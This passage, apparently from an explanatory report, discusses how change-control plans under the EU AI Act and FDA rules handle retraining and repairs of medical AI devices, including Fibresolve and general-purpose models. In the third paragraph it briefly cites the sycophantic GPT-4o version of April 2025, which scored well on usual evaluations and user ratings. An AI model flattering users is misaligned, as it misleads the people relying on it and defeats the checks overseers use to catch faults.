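The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains a similar exception. Under Article 43, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn in use, a change does not count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This exception does not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted applies its high-risk rules to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

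### Which repairs suit a plan

A plan works best when the manufacturer can predict the kind of change it will need and measure the result. Fibresolve gives a yes-or-no answer to one question, and in nearly 95% of the test cases a tissue sample helped establish the correct answer. The company could plan in advance to retrain Fibresolve on scans from any new scanner that lowers its accuracy, and set the pass mark it must meet. The company would then not have to wait for the FDA, but it would still have to collect and label the new scans.

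Unfamiliar faults are harder to plan for. The manufacturer may need a new input or a different kind of test, and either would probably require a new application. Even if the plan permits retraining, its tests may not measure the fault, and the manufacturer would have to go back to the regulator to change the plan. If OpenAI had been working under such a plan in April 2025, with pass marks based on its usual evaluations and users' ratings, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o might well have passed, because it did well on both.

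Repairing a new fault may therefore still have to wait for a review, and the delay is longest for faults that nobody predicted. Until the repair is ready, the manufacturer can warn users, withdraw the device or restrict its use, much as Waymo kept its cars off freeways. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will monitor for unknown risks and respond to them. This should help to find such faults, but it does not authorise a repair.

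General-purpose systems also fit poorly, because a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and a chatbot that answers any medical question has too many uses to set pass marks for each. In August, the FDA (2026) was still seeking views on how to assess and monitor devices that use generative AI, which produces text or pictures. It received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

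A manufacturer could still build a narrow device on a general model, such as software that only summarises X-ray reports, and measure how often it leaves out a finding. But if the manufacturer rents the model, the provider decides when to change it. The manufacturer would need the old version to remain available until the new one had passed every test in the plan. Many developers have lost access to an old model before they finished replacing it.
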